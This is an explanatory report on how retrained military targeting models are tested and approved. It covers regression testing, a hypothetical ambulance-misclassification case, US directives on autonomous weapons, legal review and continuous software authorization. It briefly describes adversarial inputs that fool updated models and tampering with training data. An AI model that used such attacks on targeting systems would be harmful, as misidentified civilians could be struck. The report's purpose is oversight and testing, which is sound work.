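# Validating Retrained Targeting Models Without Human Testers

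## What must be checked when a targeting model is retrained, and who checks it

A targeting model is a machine-learning model that detects, identifies or ranks possible military targets from sensor or other data. It may draw a box around a vehicle in a drone image and label it "military vehicle" with a score. It may also rank thousands of such detections by priority for a commander's staff. Armed forces already use such software on a large scale. According to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), US Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude, running inside Palantir's Maven Smart System, to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 campaign against Iran.

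A targeting model performs worse as the things it has to recognise change, for example when an army welds cages onto its tanks or starts moving ammunition in civilian vans. Engineers call this loss of performance drift. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) attributes it to new missions, enemies who adapt, and general changes in the world. Developers usually respond by retraining the model on new data, which changes its learned parameters and produces a new version. Before that version goes into use, someone or something has to confirm that it works and that it is no worse than the version it replaces.

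### Why retraining is unlike a software patch

When a programmer patches ordinary software, most of the program stays the same. A reviewer can read the edited lines, trace which other parts of the program depend on them, and usually say which parts have not changed.

A reviewer cannot read a trained model in the same way. Developers start with training data, a large set of examples from which the model learns. For a recogniser, each example has a label, the recorded right answer, such as "tank" or "ambulance". An algorithm then repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs match the labels well. A model that works on images may have hundreds of millions of parameters, and, according to the Department of Defense guidebook, they generally have no straightforward meaning in terms of the problem. Retraining can change all of them at once. A reviewer who compared the parameters before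 and after would see that nearly all of them had changed, but could not tell whether the model still recognised ambulances. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI, adds that two training runs on the same data can produce two different models.

A retrained model can behave differently on any input, including inputs that have nothing to do with the reason for retraining. A regression is a fault in a new version on something the old version did correctly. Developers of conventional software routinely look for and fix regressions before a release. In machine learning, the retraining that improves a model tends to introduce regressions too. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a paper on image classifiers, measures them as the share of all test examples that are negative flips, which are examples that the old model got right and the new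 one gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse.

*Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) found that negative flips were prevalent in language classifiers even when developers had changed the training process only slightly. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) studied the case closest to military practice, in which developers add new examples to the old ones and retrain. The new model was more accurate overall but made errors on some inputs that the old model had handled correctly. Blending the parameters of the two models reduced the number of negative flips by up to a factor of three, but some remained for a tester to find.

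An update can also make a model easier to fool in ways that ordinary test images do not reveal. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes deliberately altered inputs that fool the new version of a model but did not fool the old one. This matters for targeting because an enemy has good reason to try such attacks. All of this evidence comes from civilian classifiers, so the rates may not carry over to military ones. But the problem results from how such models learn, and military developers train theirs in the same way.

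### How an average hides a regression

Testers measure a model on held-out data, labelled examples that developers keep out of training, because a model could otherwise score well by memorising the answers. Even held-out data loses its value if developers see the results and keep adjusting the model until the score rises. The Department of Defense manual therefore distinguishes a test dataset, which developers and testers share, from an independent test dataset, which the developers never see.

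Suppose the model has one job, to say whether an image shows a military vehicle. It can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is a "military vehicle" call on something else, and a false negative is a military vehicle that the model misses. Three common measures follow from counting these:

- Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct.
- Precision is the share of "military vehicle" calls that are correct, or true positives divided by true positives plus false positives.
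- Recall is the share of actual military vehicles that the model finds, or true positives divided by true positives plus false negatives.

In a hypothetical test on 10,000 held-out images, 2,000 show military vehicles and 400 show ambulances. The old version makes 600 errors and the retrained version makes 450.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---:|---:|
| Military vehicles found, of 2,000 | 1,700 | 1,800 |
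| Military vehicles missed | 300 | 200 |
| False "military vehicle" calls, all images | 300 | 250 |
| False "military vehicle" calls on the 400 ambulances | 4 | 16 |
| Total errors | 600 | 450 |
| Accuracy | 94.0% | 95.5% |
| Precision | 85.0% | 87.8% |
| Recall | 85.0% | 90.0% |

Every headline measure improves and the total number of false positives falls, but the model now mistakes 4 in 100 ambulances for military vehicles, up from 1 in 100.

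Ambulances make up only 4 percent of the images, so 12 extra errors on them add 0.12 percentage points to the overall error rate, and 162 more correct answers on the other images more than offset that. The new version could misclassify 165 of the 400 ambulances, about 41 percent, and still make fewer total errors than the old one. A release gate (a rule that a new version must pass before deployment) based only on total errors would let it through.

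The total also doesn't show how many individual answers changed. A net gain of 150 could mean 162 positive flips and 12 negative ones, or 600 positive flips and 450 negative ones. In the second case, the new version would have fixed every old mistake and made 450 new ones. To tell these cases apart, a tester has to run a regression test, which compares both versions' answers on the same images one by one. Under the Department of Defense guidebook, regression testing of models that go on learning has to cover worst-case as well as average performance.

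However, a computer can count errors on ambulances only if somebody has labelled them as ambulances. If the labels had recorded only "military vehicle" and "other", the 16 false calls would have been hidden among the 250. There may also be no signal from the model itself that reliably predicts which answers an update will spoil. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) reports that no universal signal does so for language models. A tester would also want to know whether chance could explain a rise from 4 to 16 on so few images.

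### Five confirmations

Testing a model's answers is only part of what must happen before a new version is used. American practice has five separate confirmations, which people who discuss "approval" of military AI often treat as one.

| Confirmation | Question it answers | Who usually gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's test | Does this version meet its specification? | The developer, with government developmental testers checking the work |
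| Operational test | Does the system work for its users in realistic conditions, against a realistic enemy? | An operational test agency of the armed service |
| Authorization to operate | Is the security risk of running this software on this network acceptable? | An authorizing official, who answers for the decision |
| Legal review | Can forces use this weapon in accordance with the law, above all the law of war? | Lawyers for the service or agency acquiring it |
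| Senior approval | Should the department develop, and later field, this autonomous weapon? | Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |

A model may meet its specification and still be of little help to a crew that has seconds to act on its output. The think tank CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures of a module may not correlate directly with operational performance. The specification can also be flawed. The Department of Defense guidebook gives the example of a chemical-attack detector whose developers are rewarded for catching every attack. Training then increases false alarms, possibly until the device is unusable.

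An authorization to operate concerns security. The authorizing official checks whether the software makes the network vulnerable and, for a trained model, whether an enemy could have tampered with its training data. A fully secure version may still be very bad at recognising ambulances.

Every weapon needs legal review, whether or not it is autonomous, according to a commentary in War on the Rocks. Far fewer need approval from the three senior officials. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a directive on weapons that can select and engage targets by themselves, does not require this approval for a weapon whose operator still selects the targets. Much targeting software therefore never goes before these officials.

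If the specification required 95 percent accuracy, the retrained model in the example would pass the developer's test, which the old version would have failed. The authorizing official would find nothing wrong with its security, and a lawyer could properly conclude that forces can use the weapon lawfully. Only the two kinds of test can catch the ambulance regression, and only if the test plan counts ambulances separately.

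Not every new version goes through all five again. Somebody has to decide which changes are large enough to reopen an earlier approval, and the guidebook describes this decision as especially burdensome when models change often. Kane and Chaudhry describe a Barrier Removal Board, created under the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which can waive testing requirements not set by statute.

### Approving a model and approving a strike

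None of these confirmations authorises an attack. Approving a model means accepting a version for a range of future uses, before anyone knows what images it will process. A commander or operator must separately decide whether to attack a particular target at a particular time, under the law of war and the rules of engagement then in force. That decision requires facts that no model test contains, such as who is standing near the target at that moment.

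The second approval, in which a person looks at every proposed target, does not make up for weaknesses in the first, partly because a regression shows up only across many cases. An officer who sees a single image marked "military vehicle" cannot tell from it that the model now mistakes ambulances for military vehicles four times as often as it did before last week's update. If the image shows an ambulance, the officer may catch the mistake, given a clear picture and enough time, but will have no reason to look harder than before.

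Reviewers may have little time to check each target. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds on average, although several people can review them in parallel. Kane and Chaudhry also point to automation bias, the tendency of people to defer to a machine's recommendation, and think that fluent output with precise coordinates makes it worse. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI supports.

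The case is even stronger for a fully autonomous weapon, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. No person reviews the individual target before the attack, so errors that the model's testers missed are not caught.

### Which human roles could software take over?

When developers retrain a targeting model, can automated regression tests and held-out data replace trusted people in confirming that the new version works and is no worse than the last? People can label data, design tests, run them, judge the results, or sign off, and the answer may differ for each role.

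Running the tests is the easiest step to automate. Once the images, labels and pass marks exist, a computer can run both versions on 10,000 images and count the flips. The Department of Defense manual tells test organisations to automate regression testing, among other kinds, "to the maximum extent possible".

Labelling is harder to automate. Software can propose labels, but if they come from a model with the same blind spots as the one under test, they will contain the same mistakes and the test will not reveal them. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, teams should expect substantial manual effort in preparing data, even with automated assistance. The guidebook also calls for people to review whether the data match the system's operating environment, because good metrics for that are generally lacking.

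A test's designer must decide which kinds of vehicle to count separately. In the example, somebody had to think of ambulances. School buses, fire engines and farm tractors might also need separate counts, and no test set can cover everything. In *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, a presentation of the guidebook, Jordan and Sparrow (2025) repeat its conclusion that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. The designer must therefore choose, and an automated test will keep applying that choice after the enemy has changed its vehicles again.

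Judging the test results requires weighing different kinds of error against each other. Suppose the new version finds 100 more military vehicles than the old one but misclassifies 12 more ambulances. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after a misclassification, how common ambulances are where the system will operate, and how much weight the force gives each kind of error. A release gate can apply the decision automatically, for instance by rejecting any version that misclassifies more than 1 percent of ambulances, but someone still has to choose that threshold.

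Signing differs from the other four because it is meant to make a named person answerable. A program can block or allow a release, but nobody can discipline it or call it before an inquiry. A person must therefore sign, but not necessarily for every version. An official could instead sign once for a release gate and let every version that passes it go into use. The official would then be answerable for versions he or she had never examined, and the quality of the gate would matter far more.

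## Official rules for autonomous weapons whose software has changed

Two U.S. Department of Defense documents set most of the rules for weapons with retrained models. Directive 3000.09, last reissued in January 2023, sets policy on weapons with autonomous functions. Manual 5000.101, issued in December 2024, contains the procedures for operational tests of systems that use AI. The duty to review weapons for legality comes from other sources, including a treaty.

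A hypothetical loitering munition, a small armed drone that circles over an area until it finds something to attack, illustrates how these rules would apply. Its model recognises military vehicles, and it passed its initial operational test last year. The enemy has since welded cages onto its tanks, so developers have retrained the model on new images. The new version finds the caged tanks, but nobody has noticed yet that it also mistakes 4 in 100 ambulances for military vehicles, up from 1 in 100.

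### Which systems the directive covers

The directive covers semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones. A semi-autonomous weapon's software may find, identify and prioritise candidate targets, but the weapon engages only those targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The munition is semi-autonomous if it shows each candidate to its operator and waits for the operator to select one, but autonomous if it chooses which vehicle to attack.

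The military's intended use of a weapon determines which rules apply to its next software update, so identical drones running the same model could fall under different rules. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius drones made by Anduril, an American defence company. They can reportedly carry out a whole mission by themselves, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each attack.

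The directive does not cover unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapon systems. Its testing rules would probably not apply if the same retrained model ran on a surveillance drone whose images guided artillery fire, even though an ambulance misclassified as a military vehicle could be hit just as badly.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, objects to this focus on the drone or missile. The directive's definition depends on who or what selects the target, and software that combines sensor feeds and assigns targets to weapons can also select targets. CSIS wants the definition to cover any such software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This would extend the definition, but perhaps less than it appears to, because software that ranks targets and sends every proposal to an officer would still be semi-autonomous at most.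 It would therefore need testing but not senior approval.

### Testing after a change

Section 3 of the directive requires "appropriate" verification and testing of any change made after the initial operational test, to ensure that critical safety features have not degraded. The rule covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, however the department buys them. Testers must use the best methods the department has, and automated tools such as simulation "whenever feasible". The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads the independent test office that the Pentagon cut back in 2025, decides much of the detail.

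Testers must also look for new operating states. An operating state is a variable, or set of variables, that reflects the status of the system. The munition might have five: transit, search, track, attack and abort. A state transition matrix describes the system's ability to move from one state to another. In a simple hypothetical version, it would look like this:

| Current state | States the munition can enter next |
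|---|---|
| Transit | Search, abort |
| Search | Track, abort |
| Track | Search, attack, abort |
| Attack | Abort |

If the director orders it, each new or revised state gets its own additional testing, and a change to the matrix may require a new operational test of the whole system. Suppose programmers let the munition go straight from search to attack when time is short. That adds an entry to the second row and removes a stage at which the operator or the software might have caught a mistake, so a test of the whole system would be the natural response.

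Retraining fits this scheme badly. The ambulance regression adds no states or transitions. The munition could always move from search to track when it detected something that looked like a military vehicle, and after retraining it does so for more ambulances. A tester who treats the matrix as a list of permitted transitions will find no change.

In probability theory, however, a transition matrix usually contains the chance of each move. On that reading, almost any retraining changes the matrix, and the director could demand a full operational test every time. The directive's definition allows either reading.

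The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives machine learning as an example of something that can change a system's operating state. It says that after such a change, the system goes through testing again to confirm that it has kept its safety features and still operates as intended. This is sensible, but firmer than the directive's own text, which lets the director decide how extensive the retest should be.

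"Critical safety features" is equally open to interpretation, and the directive's glossary doesn't define it. It might mean the abort command, the geographic limits on the flight and the timer that ends the mission. An automated test could confirm that all of these still work but not check whether the model recognizes an ambulance.

Another clause offers better protection by requiring the armed services to monitor their weapons for changes that call for more testing, so that they stay confident the weapons will avoid unintended engagements. An unintended engagement is a use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, which includes hitting an ambulance by mistake. But the directive's standard is to reduce such engagements to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job, and it gives no number, so someone still has to decide whether 4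 in 100 is acceptable.

The drafters expected weapons to need quick updates. Testers must confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's algorithms on new input data. For weapons that need senior approval, the approving officials must also verify before fielding that reprogramming can correct unintended behaviour in time. However, the rules set no timetable for the testing that must follow each change.

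### When retraining reopens the senior approval

Before formal development of an autonomous weapon, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the one for research and engineering. Four groups of weapons are exempt:

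- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously
- weapons under an operator's supervision that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, by engaging equipment in sudden or massed attacks
- weapons under an operator's supervision that defend deployed uncrewed craft by engaging equipment
- weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment

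So if the munition attacks only vehicles that its operator has selected, retrained versions of it never go to these officials, however much its behaviour has changed. A commander in the field needs their specific approval to modify it to choose its own targets.

A modified version of an autonomous munition that already has senior approval needs a new review, before development and again before fielding, if any of its algorithms, missions, operating environments, target sets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially" differ. The difference must also be large enough to take the weapon outside the scope of what the officials approved.

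Retraining on civilian vans that carry ammunition would very likely qualify, because it adds a new kind of target. Retraining on caged tanks is a less clear case. The targets, mission and environment are the same, but the cages are a countermeasure, and whether they count as unexpected depends on what the earlier reviewers expected.

It is also unclear whether retraining changes the algorithms. Developers can keep the same training procedure and network design and still change every parameter, so the answer depends on whether "algorithms" includes the parameters. There is also no threshold, such as a rise in a particular error rate, for what counts as a substantial change. The ambulance regression might be good evidence of one, but only if a tester had already found it.

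Under the directive's wording, a service must compare each new version with the weapon that senior officials approved, which may be many versions old. This helps to prevent gradual drift. If a service compared each version only with the one before it, it could make twenty small changes, judge each one minor, and end up with a very different weapon.

The directive does not specify who compares the new version of a weapon with the old one. The services, Special Operations Command and defence agencies must submit any weapon that needs approval, so in practice the organisation that wants the new version makes the initial judgement. It can ask the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, a body of officials from the offices involved in the review, whether a weapon needs to go to the senior officials, but the group gives this advice only on request. The department's acquisition guidance must require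 a written record when a service decides that a weapon belongs to an exempt group. The directive has no similar requirement for when a service decides that a modification is too small to need approval.

In cases of urgent military need, any of the four senior officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review. The waiver covers the senior approvals and related checks, but the separate duties to test changes and conduct a legal review still apply. The Congressional Research Service notes that a fiscal year 2026 law requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver and to send it a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029.

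The public knows little about how officials apply these rules. Breaking Defense quoted a 2019 Pentagon statement that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. The news site inferred that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or every one that did had received a waiver. After the 2023 revision, the department declined to discuss reviews of particular systems with reporters, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). There is therefore no public example of officials deciding whether a retrained model was substantially different.

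### Test data that developers never see

Manual 5000.101 applies to AI-enabled systems whether or not they are armed. It therefore covers the surveillance drone that falls outside the directive, provided the Department of Defense acquires the drone through the usual channels. The manual does not yet cover generative AI, reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) or other advanced methods, which the department plans to add when test procedures mature. It therefore does not cover Claude, the generative AI that Central Command used to rank targets in Iran.

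For models that learn from labelled examples, such as the munition's, the manual distinguishes four kinds of dataset.

| Dataset | Purpose | Relation to the developers |
|---|---|---|
| Training | To teach the model | Developers use it to build the model |
| Validation | To check how well the model is learning and adjust the settings of the training process | Drawn from the same population as the training data |
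| Test | To measure the model's abilities and limits once training is complete | Developers and testers share it |
| Independent test | To evaluate performance on new examples under operational conditions | Testers withhold it from developers |

The independent test dataset must not share any examples with the other three. It should represent real operations and allow for faulty or misleading inputs. Some of its examples should resemble the training data, and others should differ from it to show how the model performs under new conditions. Real and synthetic images are both allowed. The dataset should grow over time, and test plans should specify how.

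This growth is essential for a retrained model. If testers assembled their independent dataset last year, it contains no caged tanks, so they can use it to check whether the new version has become worse at old tasks but not whether it recognizes caged tanks. The force may have only a few hundred images of caged tanks, and because the manual forbids developers and testers from sharing data, each image can be used either to improve the model or to test it independently. The manual sets no rule for dividing scarce images, and a commander who is losing munitions to cages will probably want the developers to have most of them.

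The program manager, who runs the project that delivers the system, must establish a "trusted agent" together with the test organisations. The agent helps to develop and maintain the test datasets, and to choose and hold back the data for the independent test. The testers' involvement matters because a program manager has an interest in delivering a working system on time. The agent is also important for automated testing, because a computer can run the independent test in minutes, but the result is only useful if someone has kept the images away from the developers.

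### What triggers a retest, and how much of it software can run

The program manager must specify, in the plan for maintaining the system, which events require a fielded system to repeat operational testing, since the manual does not list them. A trigger could be a new kind of target, a fall in accuracy, or every tenth version. Test plans must state when, how and how often developers train the model and what regression testing will follow. They must also track versions of models and data, so a tester can tell which version produced which result.

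These requirements are useful, but much depends on a document the program manager writes. For systems on the central test office's oversight list, that office reviews and approves the test plans. For other systems, a program manager could set the trigger so high that the ambulance regression never reached an operational tester. A high trigger would also reduce the work of deciding, for each version, which changes reopen an approval.

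The manual's instruction to automate covers functional, performance, security and regression tests, and applies to planning tests as well as running them. One method the manual mentions is differential testing, in which a computer gives the same inputs to similar systems and treats any disagreement as a sign of a possible fault. If the old version of the munition's model misidentified 4 of the 400 ambulances in a test set and the new version misidentified 16, this method would pick out at least 12 images on which the two disagree. Determining which version was right would still require a person, or at least a correct label.

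Test organisations remain responsible for analysis and evaluation, which the instruction to automate does not cover. Some of the required evidence can come only from people using the system. Operational testers must assess whether users can predict what the system will do, and whether they notice and react when it behaves unexpectedly. Retraining can disrupt both abilities. An operator who has learned over several months that the old version rarely confuses ambulances with military vehicles will expect the same of the new one, and testing the model alone cannot measure the effect of that confidence.

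The manual also requires operational testing to keep pace with the model's development. That may be impossible in a fast-moving war. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, point out that testing a model can take longer than producing the next version. If testing took six weeks and retraining took two, testers would finish with a model already three versions old.

### Legal review of a modified weapon

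Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states that have joined the protocol to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of any new weapon, means or method of warfare they study, develop, acquire or adopt, in some or all circumstances. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. Wood and Hamilton write that the country has nevertheless reviewed weapons as a matter of policy since 1974 to determine whether forces could use them lawfully.

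Article 36 refers to a "new" weapon and does not mention modifications. The American Directive 3000.09 does, requiring the military services to ensure a legal review when they intend to acquire, procure or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. Neither text specifies whether a new set of learned parameters makes a weapon new or modified.

There is a good case that retraining a munition's targeting model calls for a new legal review. The law of war requires forces to distinguish military targets from civilians and protected objects such as ambulances. The lawyer who approved the munition relied on tests of how well the old model did this. Retraining can change the model's response to any input, so the lawyer cannot assume that the findings on ambulances still hold, even if the developers meant only to change how it recognizes tanks.

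The opposing argument is that not every retraining should count as a modification, because the review is meant to determine whether a weapon has lawful uses. A weapon that could be used lawfully when it misidentified 1 in 100 ambulances does not become illegal in itself at 4 in 100, although commanders must still take the higher error rate into account when they decide where to use it. If every retraining counted as a modification, lawyers would have to review a weapon every week or two, and most of those reviews would find nothing of legal interest.

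Both arguments have merit, and together they support a conditional rule. A lawyer could approve a weapon within stated limits, such as a maximum error rate on ambulances and a defined set of targets and environments. The existing review would then cover later versions unless they fell outside those limits, in which case they would need a new review. Software could check the error rates. But the arrangement would fail if the limits left out something important, so the lawyer would have to understand the tests well enough to know what they did not measure.

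Wood and Hamilton propose starting the review earlier by placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, to give advice during development if the company wants it. They argue that when a review begins only once a weapon is ready for deployment, officials fall behind the technology, and developers must redo every version built on a faulty one if the review finds a defect. The legal review, the senior review and testing all use the same evidence, so early advice could speed up all three. But the company would decide whether to take the advice, so the proposal could improve a formal review but not replace it.

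Britain has ratified Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 binds it. Its main rules on military AI are in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. They apply to AI across British defence, so targeting software in a headquarters comes under the same rules as a model inside a munition. Defence organisations must also appoint senior officers who answer for the responsible use of AI. The American directive applies its strongest controls mainly to weapons that act without an operator. The British rules have no such sharp boundary, but their general duty to manage risk leaves more to the judgement of the people who apply it.

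### Rules under revision

The American directive may soon change, if it has not already. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year after that. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline, but Wood and Hamilton, writing 20 days after it, still treated the 2023 version as current. The department must tell the defence committees in Congress about any change within 30 days.

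The same memorandum ordered the department to make its other AI policies consistent with it, which could affect the manual too. It also gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. Those methods could make regression tests more consistent across the services, although parts may be classified.

Much of the public discussion has been about definitions. Just Security has called on the department to explain how narrow a "specific target group" has to be. The directive's examples include a particular formation of enemy tanks. If an operator sends drones against such a formation and it scatters before they arrive, it is unclear whether the drones may search for the individual tanks and still count as semi-autonomous. A broader definition would also put more weapons in the exempt category, where retraining does not require senior approval, however much it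 changes the model.

In a letter to the secretary of defense, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the department would reduce the risks if the revision shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force.

Congress may also put some of the rules into law. A draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026 would write the existing review process into statute and specify testing criteria, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The waiver board that the Pentagon created in 2026 can set aside testing requirements, but not those set by statute. The bill would also require weapons to keep records of how they selected targets, and create a central store of data on failures and near misses. Testers could turn those records into new test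 cases. For example, if a munition tracked an ambulance before its operator stopped the attack, the images could go into the independent test dataset for the next version.

### What the rules leave to machines and to people

Under the texts of 2023 and 2024, software may run nearly all the tests on a retrained model, and testers must automate them where they can. The software may compare versions, detect drift in the incoming data and raise an alarm. The manual also envisages automated systems that disengage a fielded system when it performs badly, and a way to return to an earlier version.

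The rules assign other tasks to people. Senior officials approve an autonomous weapon, and only the deputy secretary can waive their review. Lawyers assess its legality. The test director decides how much testing a change requires, the program manager sets the criteria for a retest, and the trusted agent looks after the test data. The working group that advises on senior review is limited to government employees and serving members of the armed forces, so contractors cannot join.

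Neither the directive nor the manual requires a named person to approve each retrained version. A program manager could define the retest criteria so that routine retraining did not trigger a retest, and the test director could accept automated tests as "appropriate" for such changes. Every version that passed could then go into use without anyone outside the program examining it, as long as its network authorization remained valid and it stayed within the earlier senior and legal approvals. Under the current rules, an official could therefore approve a release gate once and let software apply it to each later version.

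The department's public account of responsibility does not quite match this arrangement. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports a defense official's statement that the human operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for the lawful use of an AI tool. But the operator who launches the munition did not choose the test images or write the retest criteria, and may not know that the model recently changed.

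## Continuous authorization of military software

A retrained model that satisfies the rules for weapons still needs an authorization to operate, in which an official accepts the security risk of running it on a military network. The Pentagon has traditionally granted these authorizations one system at a time, on paper, over months. It now prefers to approve a software development process once and use automated checks to clear each release. This is very close to having an official approve the checks without ever seeing the individual versions.

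### The ordinary authorization

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act makes agencies responsible for securing their own systems. They follow the Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) designed. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, follows a hypothetical program manager through this process as they try to field a drone swarm that runs commercial AI.

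The manager first has to find an authorizing official whose authority covers the intended users. There is no central directory, and the Department of the Air Force alone has had more than two dozen such officials, for areas such as aircraft, logistics and space operations. The manager then rates the sensitivity of the system's data and selects security controls, which are required safeguards such as encryption, access rules or a routine for installing patches. NIST's catalogue contains over 1,000 controls, and several hundred apply to most military systems. Contractors put the controls in place and gather evidence that they work. An assessor, who may be a contractor, checks the evidence, and the authorizing official, who must work for the government, decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

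The evidence package includes a security plan describing the system and its controls, a plan for assessing those controls, a report on the risks, and a list of known weaknesses with dates for fixing them. In Carroll's example, the package is accurate when the contractor compiles it but may be out of date by the time the official reads it. An official can be responsible for hundreds of systems with only a handful of staff, and often lacks deep technical knowledge of each one. Officials therefore approve a package more readily if it looks complete and familiar, regardless of how secure the system is.

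Nobody knows how long authorization takes on average. Carroll searched public and internal government sources for baseline figures and found none. A cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 projects found timelines of up to 36 months, and at least one program faced a backlog of more than a year with the officials it approached. Estimates differ because program managers start counting when they award a contract, while officials start when they receive a complete package.

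The authorization lasts up to three years, and often only one. During that time a "significant" change may have to go back to the official, but the rules do not define "significant" precisely. A manager with an urgent update can install it and later defend the judgement that it was not significant, or hold it back for months.

This test suits retraining about as poorly as the weapons directive's test does. When developers retrain the loitering munition's model on caged tanks, the program code, the network connections and the sensitivity of the data may all stay the same. A manager could reasonably conclude that nothing significant has changed in the system's security, despite the ambulance regression. Sending the new version back to an assessor might not help either, because the assessor in Carroll's example is unfamiliar with AI and asks for documents that nobody can produce for a trained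 model.

### Approving the pipeline instead of each release

Most modern software reaches its users through a pipeline, a chain of automated tools that builds, tests and delivers each change a developer makes. The Pentagon calls an organisation that runs such pipelines a software factory, and calls its method of combining development, security and operations DevSecOps. Under continuous authorization, the official approves the factory instead of the product.

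The founding document for continuous authorization is the Department of Defense memo *Continuous Authorization To Operate (cATO)* (2022). It requires the authorizing official to demonstrate continuous monitoring of the system's security controls, an ability to respond to cyberattacks in real or near real time, and use of an approved pipeline design. The official and the chief information security officer of the armed service or agency then take the request to the department's chief information security officer, who decides.

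An approval has no expiry date and lasts as long as the system maintains the required level of security. The department can revoke it after a security incident, a poor assessment or a change in how much risk the department will tolerate. The system keeps its ordinary authorization, but the requirement for renewing it changes.

More detail comes from the Department of Defense's *DevSecOps Continuous Authority to Operate Evaluation Criteria*. An applicant must already hold an ordinary authorization with no findings rated "high" or "very high". Assessors then examine the platform, the processes and the people who use them. Among other things, the applicant must provide:

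- a dashboard that shows the authorizing official the state of the security controls in near real time
- a description of every control gate, which is a point where the pipeline can stop a release, with a demonstration of what closes and opens it
- a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of all the components in a piece of software
- a penetration test, in which qualified outsiders try to break in, within 90 days and every year after that
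- proof that staff have the right training and that the factory separates their duties

Once approved, the factory may keep assessing and deploying software that stays within the agreed risk tolerances, without an official approving each release. Similarly, a medical regulator may approve in advance a manufacturer's plan for retraining a device. People still set the tolerances, investigate alerts, and can start a review if a problem exceeds the agreed thresholds. The department's security chief may withdraw the continuous authorization.

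### One retrained model in the pipeline

Suppose the munition's developers work in such a factory. They finish retraining on a Monday and submit the new parameter file and its training script. The pipeline packages the file with the program that loads it, then runs its checks. The results below are hypothetical, but the Pentagon's criteria include all five kinds of check.

| Check | What the software looks for | Result for the retrained model |
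|---|---|---|
| Components | Every library and other part in the package | Same libraries, one new parameter file |
| Vulnerabilities | Known security flaws in those parts | None above the permitted severity |
| Code analysis | Insecure code, both as written and while running | Nothing new, since the code has hardly changed |
| Provenance | Where the package came from, how the factory built it, and whether anyone has altered it | Record complete |
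| Configuration | Departures from approved settings, such as excessive access rights | None |

The new version passes the gate because none of these checks tested whether the model could recognize an ambulance. It would also have passed if it labelled every tractor a tank. If an engineer had accidentally swapped the "tank" and "tractor" labels before training, the parameter file would still have had the usual size and format and a complete record of its origin.

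The munition is also a separate system from the factory, with its own authorization. The criteria cover this as a separate case, using the example of the Forge, a factory that builds software for Navy ships. The factory and the ship need agreements that let software pass to the ship and results come back. The factory's approval and the munition's own authorization could both be valid even if neither authorizing official has looked at this version of the software.

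Security monitoring continues after delivery. It might detect an intruder, an unexpected connection or a program using far more memory than usual. It would probably miss a model that misidentifies an ambulance, because the software is still running normally and producing output in the expected form.

The provenance check helps somewhat with performance. It makes the parameter file harder for an enemy to replace after training, and a good record lets engineers work out which data produced a bad version. But the check can't show that the labels were right or that the images resembled the battlefield.

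A program can add a performance test to the pipeline, such as a gate that applies a regression test with a limit on ambulance errors. The Department of Defense's *Software DT&E in DevSecOps Guidebook* (2025) treats automated functional tests as a normal part of such pipelines and recommends that developmental and operational testers share their data. Cloud.mil, an official site, lists machine learning among the types of software that need their own pipelines. However, the criteria for continuous authorization set no minimum accuracy, and a software factory could meet them without any labelled images. Some image models go through an accreditation that is separate from continuous authorization.

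### Software Fast Track and the 2025 risk framework

Two reforms in 2025 tried to make authorization faster. Katie Arrington, then the Pentagon's acting chief information officer, launched the Software Fast Track program in the spring. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the Pentagon would use AI to replace the old authorization and risk management processes when it bought new software.

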